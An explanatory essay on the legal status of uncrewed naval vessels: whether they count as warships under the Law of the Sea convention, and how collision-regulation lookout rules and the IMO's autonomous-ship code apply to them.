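The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by who commands it and who crews it, as well as by its owner and markings. A commissioned officer must command the ship, and its crew must be under military discipline. The definition matters because, by long custom, only warships may stop, capture or attack other ships in wartime. (Aircraft have their own rules.)

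Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can qualify as a warship. Some say it cannot, because the convention describes a ship "manned by a crew". Others argue that an officer ashore can fulfil the purpose of the requirements. Governments developed them after abolishing privateering, in which private ships had licences to attack enemy trade, because they wanted every ship that fought to have an officer and a state that would answer for it. The US Navy's legal handbook takes the second view and accepts that a crew can do its job remotely.

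The argument from purpose is the better one while the officer is in contact, but it weakens during a long loss of contact. The captain of a crewed ship remains in command even when headquarters can't reach him. When an uncrewed ship is out of contact for a week, its only link to its officer is the orders she gave at the start. She may still be legally responsible, but she can't exercise discipline over anything aboard. The US Navy also puts a division of several vessels under one lieutenant, which raises the question of whether one person can command them all if two get into trouble at once.

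A navy can avoid the dispute over a boat that destroys itself in an attack by treating the boat as a weapon, because nobody expects a torpedo to have a captain. This argument is less convincing for a ship that fires missiles and comes home. The dispute also matters less for seizures such as those of the Saildrones, because government ships on non-commercial service are immune from other countries' jurisdiction even if they aren't warships. The Pentagon claimed immunity for the glider that China took in 2016.

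### Who keeps the lookout?

The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to naval vessels as well as merchant ships. Under Rule 5, every vessel must keep a proper lookout "at all times", by sight, hearing and any other suitable means. The lookout must be good enough to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision.

On a strict reading, somebody must be looking and listening, because sight and hearing are human senses. On the other reading, cameras and microphones are enough if they work as well as a sailor would, since the rule doesn't specify where the lookout is or what it is made of. A person ashore with live video might satisfy both readings, but that needs a fast link for the whole voyage. If somebody reviews the patrol ship for ten minutes every six hours, it has a human lookout less than 3 percent of the time, and software has to keep the lookout for the rest or the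 ship breaks the rule.

People who sail alone across oceans have the same difficulty, because they have to sleep. Sailors broadly tolerate this, although it is hard to reconcile with Rule 5. But a small yacht mostly endangers its own skipper, while an uncrewed warship of several hundred tons could sink a fishing boat and keep going.

A ship that has lost its link to its operators can't assume that others will keep clear. The regulations give priority to a vessel "not under command", meaning one that can't manoeuvre because of something exceptional, such as a broken rudder. A ship whose software still steers normally doesn't qualify just because it has lost contact. If it stops its engines when the link fails, its status is debatable, and it would at least need to show the right lights so that other crews know to avoid it.

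The IMO's code for autonomous cargo ships may eventually influence these disputes. It is voluntary, but the IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032. While drafting the code, IMO members agreed that an autonomous ship must have a human master, who needn't always be aboard. If merchant shipping comes to accept masters and lookouts ashore, navies will find it easier to argue that their own vessels comply. This precedent would help them least with a ship under radio silence, which a master ashore couldn't oversee.
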